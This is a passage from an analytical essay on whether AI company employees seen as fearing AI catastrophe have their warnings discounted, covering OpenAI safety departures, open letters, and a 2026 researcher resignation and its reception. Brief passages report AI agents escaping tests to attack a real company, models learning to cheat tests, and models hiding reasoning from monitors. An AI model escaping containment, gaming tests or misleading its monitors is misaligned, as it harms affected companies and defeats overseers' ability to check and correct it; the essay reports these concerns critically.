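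Obsolete suggests that Brundage may have kept his farewell mild because a harsh one, while putting pressure on OpenAI, might also have discouraged other careful people from working there. This is speculation, and the article acknowledges that he may simply have had few complaints. If the suggestion is right, even people who aren't worried about breaching a contract may soften what they say when they leave.

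### From about 30 people to about 16

The best-known figure about the departures is that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in 2024. It comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. He had left OpenAI in April, so he was relying partly on what he had heard since. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own count.

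The names journalists have reported make a loss of about 14 believable. Goldman lists ten people besides Kokotajlo, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April, gives 13. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. Kokotajlo said that some people from the superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, and many more employees worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. If the starting figure was 45, a loss of 14 would be 31% of these staff instead of 47%.

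Later accounts have exaggerated the figure slightly. Obsolete turned Goldman's "nearly half" into "more than half".

OpenAI's growth alone would have made the safety staff a much smaller part of the company. It had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024. A safety staff of 30 would have been 3.9% of the smaller company and 1.8% of the larger one. With only 16 left, their share was about 0.9%, so growth and departures contributed about equally to the decline. By late 2024 most employees had arrived within the past year, so colleagues were less likely than in 2023 to know the safety staff well. Kokotajlo told Goldman that a company's idea of a reasonable view depends on what most of its people think and on their incentives.

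The estimate also doesn't show why anybody left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it. He described people "individually giving up" without coordinating. Given Schulman's announcement, it would be risky to assume that all 14 had the same motive.

### Ordinary reasons to leave

Some of these people would have left even if OpenAI had taken their views very seriously. Researchers with their skills had plenty of offers, some from organisations that specialised in the same problems. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, Sutskever started a company, and Brundage wanted to do policy research at a nonprofit. Colleagues may still have discounted their concerns, since people look harder for other jobs when they are ignored. But because attractive offers were available, a resignation alone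 is weak evidence of how managers had treated the person.

OpenAI's researchers also changed jobs often. Obsolete looked up four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage co-wrote. Of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI when the papers came out, only five were still there in October 2024, which is consistent with about 30% leaving each year. At that rate, about six of 30 safety staff would have left in the first eight months of 2024, compared with the 14 implied by Kokotajlo's estimate.

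So normal turnover could account for a little under half of the departures. The comparison is rough, because some of the 29 may appear on more than one paper. It also probably overstates normal turnover, since the authors included founders of Anthropic, who had left partly over safety. The 2024 departures were also not independent. After Sutskever and Leike left, a member of the superalignment team might have left because the team no longer had a future, regardless of what managers thought of the remaining members' warnings.

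Campbell's case shows that a reorganisation can be enough to explain a departure. OpenAI dissolved her team and had no other job for her that she wanted. Executives might have dissolved the team because they were tired of hearing from people they saw as doomers, or because they thought product teams should handle safety themselves. Her testimony does not show which. She told the court that it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work". Her criticism of the company's decision would be equally valid if every executive had admired her team.

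Musk's lawyers called Campbell because her account helped their argument that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so they had reason to ask about products and little reason to ask whether colleagues had called her a doomer. Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony also appears to misdate the end of the superalignment team. It places OpenAI's announcement in late 2024, but Goldman had already reported in August that the company dissolved the team after Leike left in May.

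The court never decided whether her criticism was right. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a later legal commentary in Chinese, reported that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal, that OpenAI's counterclaims and the competition claims were still pending, and that the judge had sent the whole dispute to mediation.

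People who leave are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 12 of 30 safety staff feel that managers discount their concerns because of their views, and that nine of those 12 leave, along with five of the other 18. A journalist who interviewed only the 14 leavers would find that 64% felt this way, compared with 40% of all 30 staff. Interviewing the 16 who stayed could correct this bias, but current staff have more to lose by talking to a journalist.

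An OpenAI researcher who stayed, and who posts online as leogao, was asked whether AI companies fire people for caring about existential risk. Leogao replied that most such people who left OpenAI did so because they "felt sidelined/unhappy", which was bad but "quite different" from being fired. Leogao added that people who cared a lot often became very stressed and left largely for that reason, and that many others who worried about existential risk refused to join the company.

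These comments support Kokotajlo's claim about marginalization, and they come from someone with less reason to criticise OpenAI than he had. But they are one employee's impression, without numbers to support it, and "sidelined" could describe people whose managers either disbelieved them or had other priorities. Leogao did not think a taboo was needed to explain why colleagues left their disagreements about AI risk unresolved. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, new employees brought habits from their old companies, and most people have weak opinions about where their employer's technology is heading. On this view, many of the engineer's colleagues would not belong to any camp, and might ignore a warning because they were thinking about something else.

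Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that if worried people avoid applying to a company and those already inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered out strong views on safety, even if nobody intended it. This could also lead managers to discount the concerns of doom-leaning colleagues more heavily, because managers who have worked with fewer such colleagues must rely more on a stereotype.

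### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024. Its stated reason was that he had leaked information. He gave his own account in June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies, especially China's, from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with board members. He said the human resources department then gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. When the company later investigated him, its questioners asked what he thought about AI safety, what he had done during the board crisis, and whether the superalignment team was loyal to the company. He had been one of the few employees who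 did not sign the letter demanding that the directors resign. He said OpenAI told him that the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again.

He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing anything confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. It also said he had not been forthcoming during the investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. The two sides disagree about why he lost his job, and each has an interest in its own version.

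The question about loyalty is the closest evidence in the record of suspicion toward a group. If Aschenbrenner remembers it correctly, someone at OpenAI wondered whether an entire safety team was on the company's side. Readers in Hornsey's experiments reacted defensively to critics when they had similar doubts about the critics' motives. But five months after the board crisis, the most obvious division at OpenAI was over whether a person had supported Altman. Many people on the safety teams may not have supported him, and a manager could have distrusted them for that reason, regardless of their views on extinction.

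The memo also did not mark its author as doom-leaning, because a person who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can still want to protect a company's secrets from spies. And Aschenbrenner says he was punished for going to the board. Managers usually leave a warning unread if they discount it, so one who punishes somebody for sending it to the directors may be afraid that they will believe it.

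According to leogao, Aschenbrenner is the only person who arguably lost a job at OpenAI for acting on beliefs about existential risk, and the circumstances were "pretty complicated". Leogao thought others had acted on such beliefs to a similar extent and kept their jobs. If so, having the beliefs was not enough to get someone fired, but this doesn't show whether managers listened to the people who stayed.

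### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton, and two were from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing critics through their equity
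- to create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two former employees. Their anonymity is evidence of fear, and the signatories wrote that some of them feared retaliation. They might also have feared looking alarmist, but they did not mention ridicule or disbelief in the letter. They also raised concerns from more than one camp, listing inequality and misinformation alongside human extinction.

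They mainly complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". So they could already write to a manager, as the engineer did, but they objected that nobody outside the company could step in if the manager did nothing.

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton predicted that the whistleblowers' letter would be "a Rorschach test for whoever reads it". He expected people who already believed that AI threatened humanity to be glad that some insiders took the danger seriously, and others to see more doomers predicting disaster without compelling evidence. His prediction clearly expresses the idea that a camp affects how people hear a concern, but he made it on the day the letter came out and did not survey any readers, so it does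 not test that idea.

If Newton was right about the skeptics, only part of their reaction would be reasonable. A letter without evidence should leave skeptics with roughly the same opinion, not make them more confident that AI is safe.

Newton himself sympathised with insiders who warn about problems that have not happened yet, but he found the letter vague and thought its signatories had failed to connect their fears to particular products. The only specific complaint he found from Kokotajlo in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. This criticism was about the letter's content and did not depend on what the signatories thought about extinction. Newton also acknowledged that the agreements they were protesting against might explain why they said so little.

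OpenAI responded with the same statement about its record and the value of debate that it later gave Goldman. It had also created an anonymous hotline for employees to report concerns, which partly met the second request.

Joshua Achiam, still at OpenAI and himself worried about AGI, publicly objected to the letter for reasons that bear on how colleagues hear employees who think AI catastrophe is likely. He wrote that people who cared about the risks of AGI had always been free to discuss them, that they talked about p(doom) "nonstop", and that the companies' leaders had supported this. The only restriction was that they must not share confidential information. He warned that if safety staff claimed a right to disclose secrets whenever they felt morally obliged to, product staff would stop inviting them to meetings.

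Achiam's account suggests that expressing a high p(doom) was acceptable at OpenAI in 2024, but that seeming likely to act on it against the company could hurt a person. A manager may find it hard to separate the belief from the likelihood of acting on it. Someone who believes that a product could kill everyone has an obvious motive to leak or obstruct, so a product team might exclude a doom-leaning colleague who had never broken a confidence. Exclusion would be worse than having their concerns discounted, because a person who is not in the meeting does not learn what there is to warn about.

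Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had invited her into discussions of upcoming releases to hear her ethical concerns. She said they did this knowing that she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example shows that someone known for raising objections is not always shut out. However, worry about AI is common at her company, and Achiam was talking about a different one.

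### Records that could show a discount

The statements by departing staff describe what happened to safety work at OpenAI but contain almost nothing about how managers reacted to specific warnings from specific people. The company's internal records might show this. Useful records would include minutes of release meetings, decisions on requests for computing power, comments from pre-publication research reviews, and messages in which managers explained why they had set a concern aside. A message that said "ignore this, he thinks we're all going to die" would be direct evidence that a manager discounted one person's concern because of his views on AI risk, but an investigator would need many cases to find out whether there was a pattern.

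Musk's trial made public hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, according to Tom's Hardware, but the lawyers chose them for a dispute about money and the nonprofit's mission. The remaining claims are mostly about competition, so they are unlikely to reveal how individual safety concerns were reviewed.

An investigator with full access could first list every concern that employees raised before a release, remove the names, and have outside engineers rate how serious and well supported each one was. Colleagues would separately report which camp they had thought each employee belonged to at the time. The investigator could not infer this from the employee's team, because Hilton's description of OpenAI in 2022 shows that teammates often had different views. The investigator would also need to record each person's seniority, experience and past mistakes, which can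 justify giving their warning less weight.

Suppose this produced 40 concerns from employees seen as doom-leaning and 40 equally serious and well-supported ones from employees not seen that way, and managers looked into 12 of the first group and 22 of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. This would suggest that managers treated the two groups differently, although the groups may also have differed in some way an investigator missed.

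Whether the managers were right to check fewer of the doom-leaning employees' concerns depends on how many of each group's concerns were real. To find out, the outside engineers would have to test all 80, including the 46 that managers had ignored. If 14 of the doom-leaning employees' concerns and 13 of the others' proved real, the managers had no good reason to look into the others' concerns nearly twice as often. If the numbers were 4 and 13, the managers' choice would have been a sensible use of limited time, even though they might have ignored some of the 4 real concerns.

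## Similar warnings from different speakers

If a speaker's perceived views on AI risk affect how people hear a warning, people should react differently to similar warnings from speakers with different reputations. Several public cases allow a rough comparison, but the speakers also differed in what they claimed, when they said it and whether they accused their employer. Most of the listeners on record are journalists, officials and researchers at other companies, and few of them had to decide on a release.

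### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's team on AI ethics and worried about harms that AI was already causing. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper criticising the race to build ever larger language models. They argued that these models pick up prejudices from text on the web, use a lot of energy, and write so fluently that readers wrongly believe the models understand what they write.

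Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google said it accepted her resignation immediately, while she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviews normally took two weeks, and had ignored research on reducing models' energy use and bias. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were achieving nothing. In February 2021 it dismissed Mitchell, who had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company.

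Views on AI risk are a poor explanation for how Google treated Gebru. The managers who objected to the paper were not known for fearing extinction from AI, so this was not a case of people with that fear dismissing a present-day harm. They also had a business reason to dislike the paper, because it criticised a technology Google was already using in its search engine. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest that called Gebru's treatment research censorship, and many of her supporters also saw racism in it, because she was one of very few Black women in AI research there.

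Geoffrey Hinton's later remark is closer to a test of whether people worried about AI catastrophe discount other concerns. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, a CNN interviewer asked him about colleagues who had raised concerns at Google before him. He said their concerns were different from his and less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

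Hinton was ranking two dangers, not doubting what Gebru and Mitchell had found. Someone certain that a model would produce biased text could still rank that harm below a 10% chance of everyone dying. Hinton would have been discounting a claim only if he had given it less weight because Gebru made it. But a ranking can have the same practical effect inside a company. If a doom-leaning manager has time to investigate only one report that week, they may not investigate the one about biased outputs, even if they fully believe it.

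People who worked on present harms were dismissive in return. In AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, calls much of the talk of extinction "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". She too was judging a set of arguments, not a colleague's test result.

### Coxon's warning and his colleagues' support

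Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining rather than on a safety team. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*, he had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, so strangers had little reason to put him in a camp until they read his warning. Within days, Gizmodo labeled him in a headline, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Unlike the engineer's manager, who knows the label before hearing the warning, most people who read Coxon saw the warning first, so the label can't explain their first reaction.

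He criticised his two employers for different things. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) adds that his disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race.

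Many people in the industry publicly backed him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected their posts and listed how many views each had by about 10 September.

| Who | Job | What they wrote | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and no plan yet for superintelligence | 40.2 million |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic, formerly at Google DeepMind | No viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI | 2.0 million |
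| Drake Thomas | Technical staff at Anthropic | Would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival | 1.0 million |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Unsure of the odds of literal extinction, but the pace is terrifying | 0.5 million |

Hubinger, the safety lead, had by far the largest audience, so his doom-leaning reputation did not stop him from being heard. Wolfe, who admitted he did not know the odds, had the smallest. But Hubinger was also more senior and posted a few hours earlier, and Thomas was only replying to someone else's post, so the audience sizes can't show that blunt warnings spread further.

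Coxon claimed that senior people soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible". If they do, fear of seeming alarmist reaches the top of the companies. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was describing how worried senior people are, though, and a worried executive may still speak frankly. Dario Amodei, for example, speaks of things going "really, really badly" in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His wording is vaguer than Hubinger's "kill all humans", but the probability he gives is high.

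Messages between Anthropic employees give better support for Coxon's claim. According to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, one employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, told the same reporters that people had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme" if they spoke too publicly.

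Leahy advocates for more insiders to speak up, so he may be quick to assume that fear kept them quiet. If he and the Anthropic staff are both right, the fear mostly affected what people said to outsiders. Inside the company, colleagues had been discussing extinction in group chats all along. An engineer there might have been afraid to share concerns with a reporter but comfortable raising them with a manager.

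After Coxon's posts, some employees also went to their own executives. Six people told the reporters that AI workers were now urging senior leaders to pause development. This fits Katja Grace's account of how concern spreads. However, the employees may already have been pressing their executives in private, since many of them had signed a letter in July about the pace of development.

### Reasons outsiders gave for dismissing Coxon

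Some critics thought Coxon had planned to quit from the start. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* claims that he "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind", and complains that he was neither senior nor especially expert. His stay was short. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* puts it at roughly four months, while TechSpot says he moved from OpenAI only in July, which would make it about two.

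A short stay is weak evidence of a plan, because someone who moved to the company with the better reputation for safety and was quickly disappointed would have left just as soon. Coxon described a gradual emotional change that "kind of snapped", and said incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made him more worried. According to The Next Web, he left two months before his equity would have vested, and said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He may have gained in other ways, since Gizmodo observed that he would now have a wider choice of jobs.

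His lack of seniority is a fair reason to give less weight to his forecasts. It matters much less for his claim about what colleagues believe, because he only needed to hear what they said, and several of them confirmed it under their own names.

Other critics suspected the companies. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Fear marketing here means making a product seem powerful by saying it might end the world. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treating extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* raises the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain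 them, and quotes Reuters as saying that the biggest AI companies want either less regulation or a hand in writing it.

Some evidence supports cynicism about the companies. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat rules requiring outside audits. But this fits regulatory capture only partly. A company that spread fear to get new rules would not obviously fight them when a state proposed them, unless it wanted to write them itself.

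An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, makes a different objection. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly play down or dismiss the risk of extinction, which is odd if Big Tech invented the risk for its own benefit. The specialised AI companies alone could still profit from the story. Neither theory explains well why Anthropic would want a departing employee to tell the world, weeks before the company sold shares, that it was gambling with people's lives. Employees may also be sincere even if their company exploits their fears.

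Officials had stakes of their own. The Next Web reports that Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the alarm a "doom loop" that was easy to get caught up in. His department was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. David Sacks suspected that the resignation was orchestrated and wrote that Anthropic must pause its share sale until someone had investigated "the whistleblower". An investigation could have supported either Sacks's suspicion or Coxon's warning.

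Some objections were only about content. Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, though he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. That omission makes a warning less useful, but not less likely to be true. Employees who believe they need a solution before they raise a problem, as many did in Detert and Edmondson's research, may expect this kind of reply. Coxon later recommended slowing down and told readers that doing so could "take risk to 0%". A listener could reasonably trust him less for being so certain.

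Zeteo's editors seem to have believed the warnings but disliked the people giving them, so hostility to a speaker isn't always a sign of disbelief. The editors asked what had taken the employees so long and mocked Hubinger, who leads work on alignment, for not having a plan.

Of these reactions, the one from Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, came closest to judging people by their camp. He said in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that the extinction arguments "don't really hold water". He added that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help the companies recruit "certain types of folks". These last two remarks are about the people who accept the arguments, and a manager who agreed might expect poor judgment from them on other subjects too. Guerrero-Saade did not say that he would trust a test result less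 if it came from a colleague who accepted the arguments.

### Laughter at other companies

The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubted the warnings of mass death. Some replied "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian summary of the BBC's report. This looks at first like the ridicule that an employee worried about AI doom might fear from colleagues.

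The critics gave reasons that someone who knew nothing about Coxon could also have given. Several objected that claims about extinction rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. Coxon had suggested that AI agents might make and use biological weapons, but had not explained how. He conceded the general point in a post on X, quoted by Gulf News, writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

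Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and had just founded an AI safety research company, offered another explanation for the jokes. He said that people had talked about the idea for many years, and that AI company employees had not suddenly come to believe the week before that AI would kill everyone. By his account, some of the laughter was at the public's surprise, so even someone who shared Coxon's fears could have joined in.

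A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon at the company found the new alarm exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. This person is the closest match in the case to the engineer's manager, since both knew the speaker before hearing the warning. But a former colleague may also have opinions about Coxon's skill or temperament, and the stated objection was again about content. To isolate the effect of Coxon's perceived camp, the BBC would have had to show the same posts to colleagues who did not know who wrote them.

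### Clark's question and Pachocki's essay

Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted a much milder message. "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," he wrote, according to Slashdot. He said he was not sure, but that it would be good to know what a successful pace would look like.

In the formal models, a warning should move listeners more when it comes from someone who rarely gives one, and Clark told his readers this was his first. Yet he got much less attention than Coxon. Slashdot put Coxon in its headline and mentioned Clark as a sign that Coxon was not alone. An article on the Greek news site Reporter gave Clark one sentence, next to similar remarks by his colleagues Jakub Pachocki and Boaz Barak. Neither article reported anyone accusing Clark of a stunt or calling him a doomer.

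People treated Clark more politely than Coxon, but this may not be because he was outside the doom-leaning camp, since he had also given them much less to attack. He kept his job, accused nobody and asked a question, whereas Coxon resigned and told millions of people that they might die. Clark had not predicted extinction, so critics had little reason to demand that he describe an extinction scenario. Coxon might have had the same quiet reception if he had posted Clark's words.

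Pachocki is a better comparison because he also gave an explicit warning. He is OpenAI's chief scientist and is responsible for building its models, so nobody could call him junior or badly informed. Two days before Coxon's post, he published an essay calling for "extreme caution". According to Axios, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He did not, however, estimate the probability of extinction.

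His warning drew suspicion despite his position. *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, describes his remarks as consistent with "broader doomsaying by AI technology executives". *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*, a Romanian article in Gândul that cites the BBC, reports two other reactions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed with the warning but said it could come across as self-interested hype unless OpenAI explained its concrete reasons. Gina Neff, a professor at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's plans for AI agents were no substitute for stricter rules on harms such as fraud and job losses.

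Calvin already shared Pachocki's concern but still wanted the evidence behind it, just as the amused researchers had wanted evidence from Coxon, so skeptics aren't the only people who ask for detail. Critics thought Coxon didn't know enough, and they suspected that Pachocki's company had too much to gain. Few jobs would let an employee speak without raising some doubt of this kind.

Outsiders' reactions to Coxon, Clark and Pachocki therefore don't show a clear penalty for being doom-leaning, but too much else differed to rule one out.

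### Whether numbers changed the reception

When hundreds of people sign a statement, it is harder to blame the message on one person's temperament. Reporters' counts of signatories to the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development kept rising. Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gives a figure from late July. In September, Nolan reported more than 1,300 and The Next Web roughly 1,400.

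The signatories wrote of "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and said that society might need "the option to buy time". OpenAI replied that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. This was a friendlier answer than OpenAI gave to the 13 people behind the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. But the 2024 signatories wanted OpenAI to give up some of its power over critics, while those in 2026 wanted the government to develop tools that would restrain every company, including OpenAI's rivals, which is much easier for one company to support.

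The signatures did not persuade the Trump administration. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He could reject a pause and still believe everything the employees said about the danger.

The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how independent the signatories were. Many had read the same arguments, and all had just heard about the same incident. Some employees joked to The New York Times that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, which suggests that signing another took little new thought.

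Palisade Research's filmed interviews with current and former staff show people disagreeing about the odds and about whether to stay, whereas the signers of a joint letter all endorse the same words. Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, for example, give estimates that are far apart, so a viewer can't easily dismiss them as reciting one script. But no known study has measured whether viewers believed the interviewees more than they would have believed a letter.

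Employees have also begun to organise. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mesazhi reports that more than 100 people in the field signed another letter asking that outside evaluators be meaningfully independent of the companies they check. If those evaluators tested a model, an engineer's reputation would matter much less, because the company would also have the result from someone else.

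### The Hugging Face breach and other changes in 2026

Insiders had given similar warnings before the July breach with less effect. CNN (2026) reports that in February 2026 the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team left, saying "The world is in peril", and a departing OpenAI researcher warned that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody could yet prevent. That month, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) observed that a subject that obsessed the technology industry "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". By September, members of both parties were calling for investigations or new rules.

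The breach is an obvious possible reason for the change. After it, listeners no longer had to take an employee's word that AI agents could escape a test and attack a real company. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned models breaking out of their labs in her response to Coxon, and Marks mentioned the same kind of incident when supporting Coxon. According to Gizmodo, Coxon told Wired that his posts had spread largely because of timing, and pointed to the recent escapes.

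The letter about pacing appeared only about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, with over a thousand signatories, some of them very senior. Lichtenberg counts it among four earlier episodes, none of which produced a political response as immediate and bipartisan as the one to Coxon. So the breach and a large number of signatories together were not enough to produce that kind of response, at least not within a few weeks.

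Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres also prepared the audience. Several trackers showed American opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Mrinank Sharma, the former Safeguards Research head, resigned just as opinion was turning, and his resignation post drew about 1 million views. Jan Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million in 2024, when opposition to data centres barely existed. The link between that opposition and an audience for warnings is therefore weak. Chance may also have mattered, since it can decide which post sets off a cascade.

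The breach may have changed who was warning more than how listeners judged them. Roy Bahat, who heads the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that "sober researchers" who prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded terrified. If colleagues with no reputation for alarm start to warn about a model, a manager can no longer assume that only a doomer would.

### Executives who agree

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call for slower development. Altman also told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. An engineer could quote him to a manager who thought asking for a delay was disloyal, so the leaders' agreement may well have made concerns easier to raise. No one has published evidence on whether managers then delayed more releases.

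The executives' agreement also made outsiders more suspicious. Critics called the warnings marketing because the people giving them had shares to sell, and each executive who joined in was another person with a stake. A warning can thus become more acceptable inside a company while the public trusts it less.

By the time of Axios's November report, staff concerns had become more technical. Daily Sabah summarises two of them. One was that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to cheat on the tests and bypass safeguards. The other was that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning and give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

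Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow or hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI's said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Neither company called its employees alarmist, but spokespeople have good reasons to sound respectful about colleagues. The sources were also anonymous, so readers could not sort them by their views on AI risk.

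The engineer's 200 exam questions seemed to reveal hidden reasoning. If the staff who spoke to Axios were typical, an engineer who reported it that autumn would have been raising a common worry, and the manager would have had little reason to see it as a sign of belonging to one camp.

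## Studies that hide or change the source of a concern

Jacob Coxon, Aidan Clark and Jakub Pachocki wrote different messages, so nobody can tell how much of the public reaction was to the person and how much to the words. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and hiding or changing the author's name. If people give a concern less weight because of the camp they think its author belongs to, they should give it more weight when the name is hidden. The closest experiments come from peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers.

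### Reviewers who could not see the authors

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers at a computer science conference into two halves and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one half. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half, though 47 received only three reviews.

The researchers used the scores from reviewers who could not see the authors' names as a measure of each paper's quality. They then asked which author traits made the other reviewers more or less likely to recommend a paper of the same quality.

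| Trait | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by | Probability, if it would otherwise be 20% | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author from a top company | 2.10 | 34% | Yes |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 29% | Yes |
| Author from a top university | 1.58 | 28% | Yes |
| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 | 22% | No |
| Mostly academic authors | 1.07 | 21% | No |
| Paper from the United States | 1.01 | 20% | No |
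| At least one female author | 0.78 | 16% | No |

When Tomkins and colleagues combined their result for female authors with those of earlier studies, the disadvantage became statistically significant.

Fame and a prestigious employer are rough signs of past quality, so they are more like an engineer's track record than a camp. Shared nationality is the closest of these traits to a camp, because the reviewer and the author may both belong to the same group. Shared nationality had no clear effect, but the data are consistent with anything from a 29% decrease in the odds to an 86% increase, so a sizeable bias could have gone undetected.

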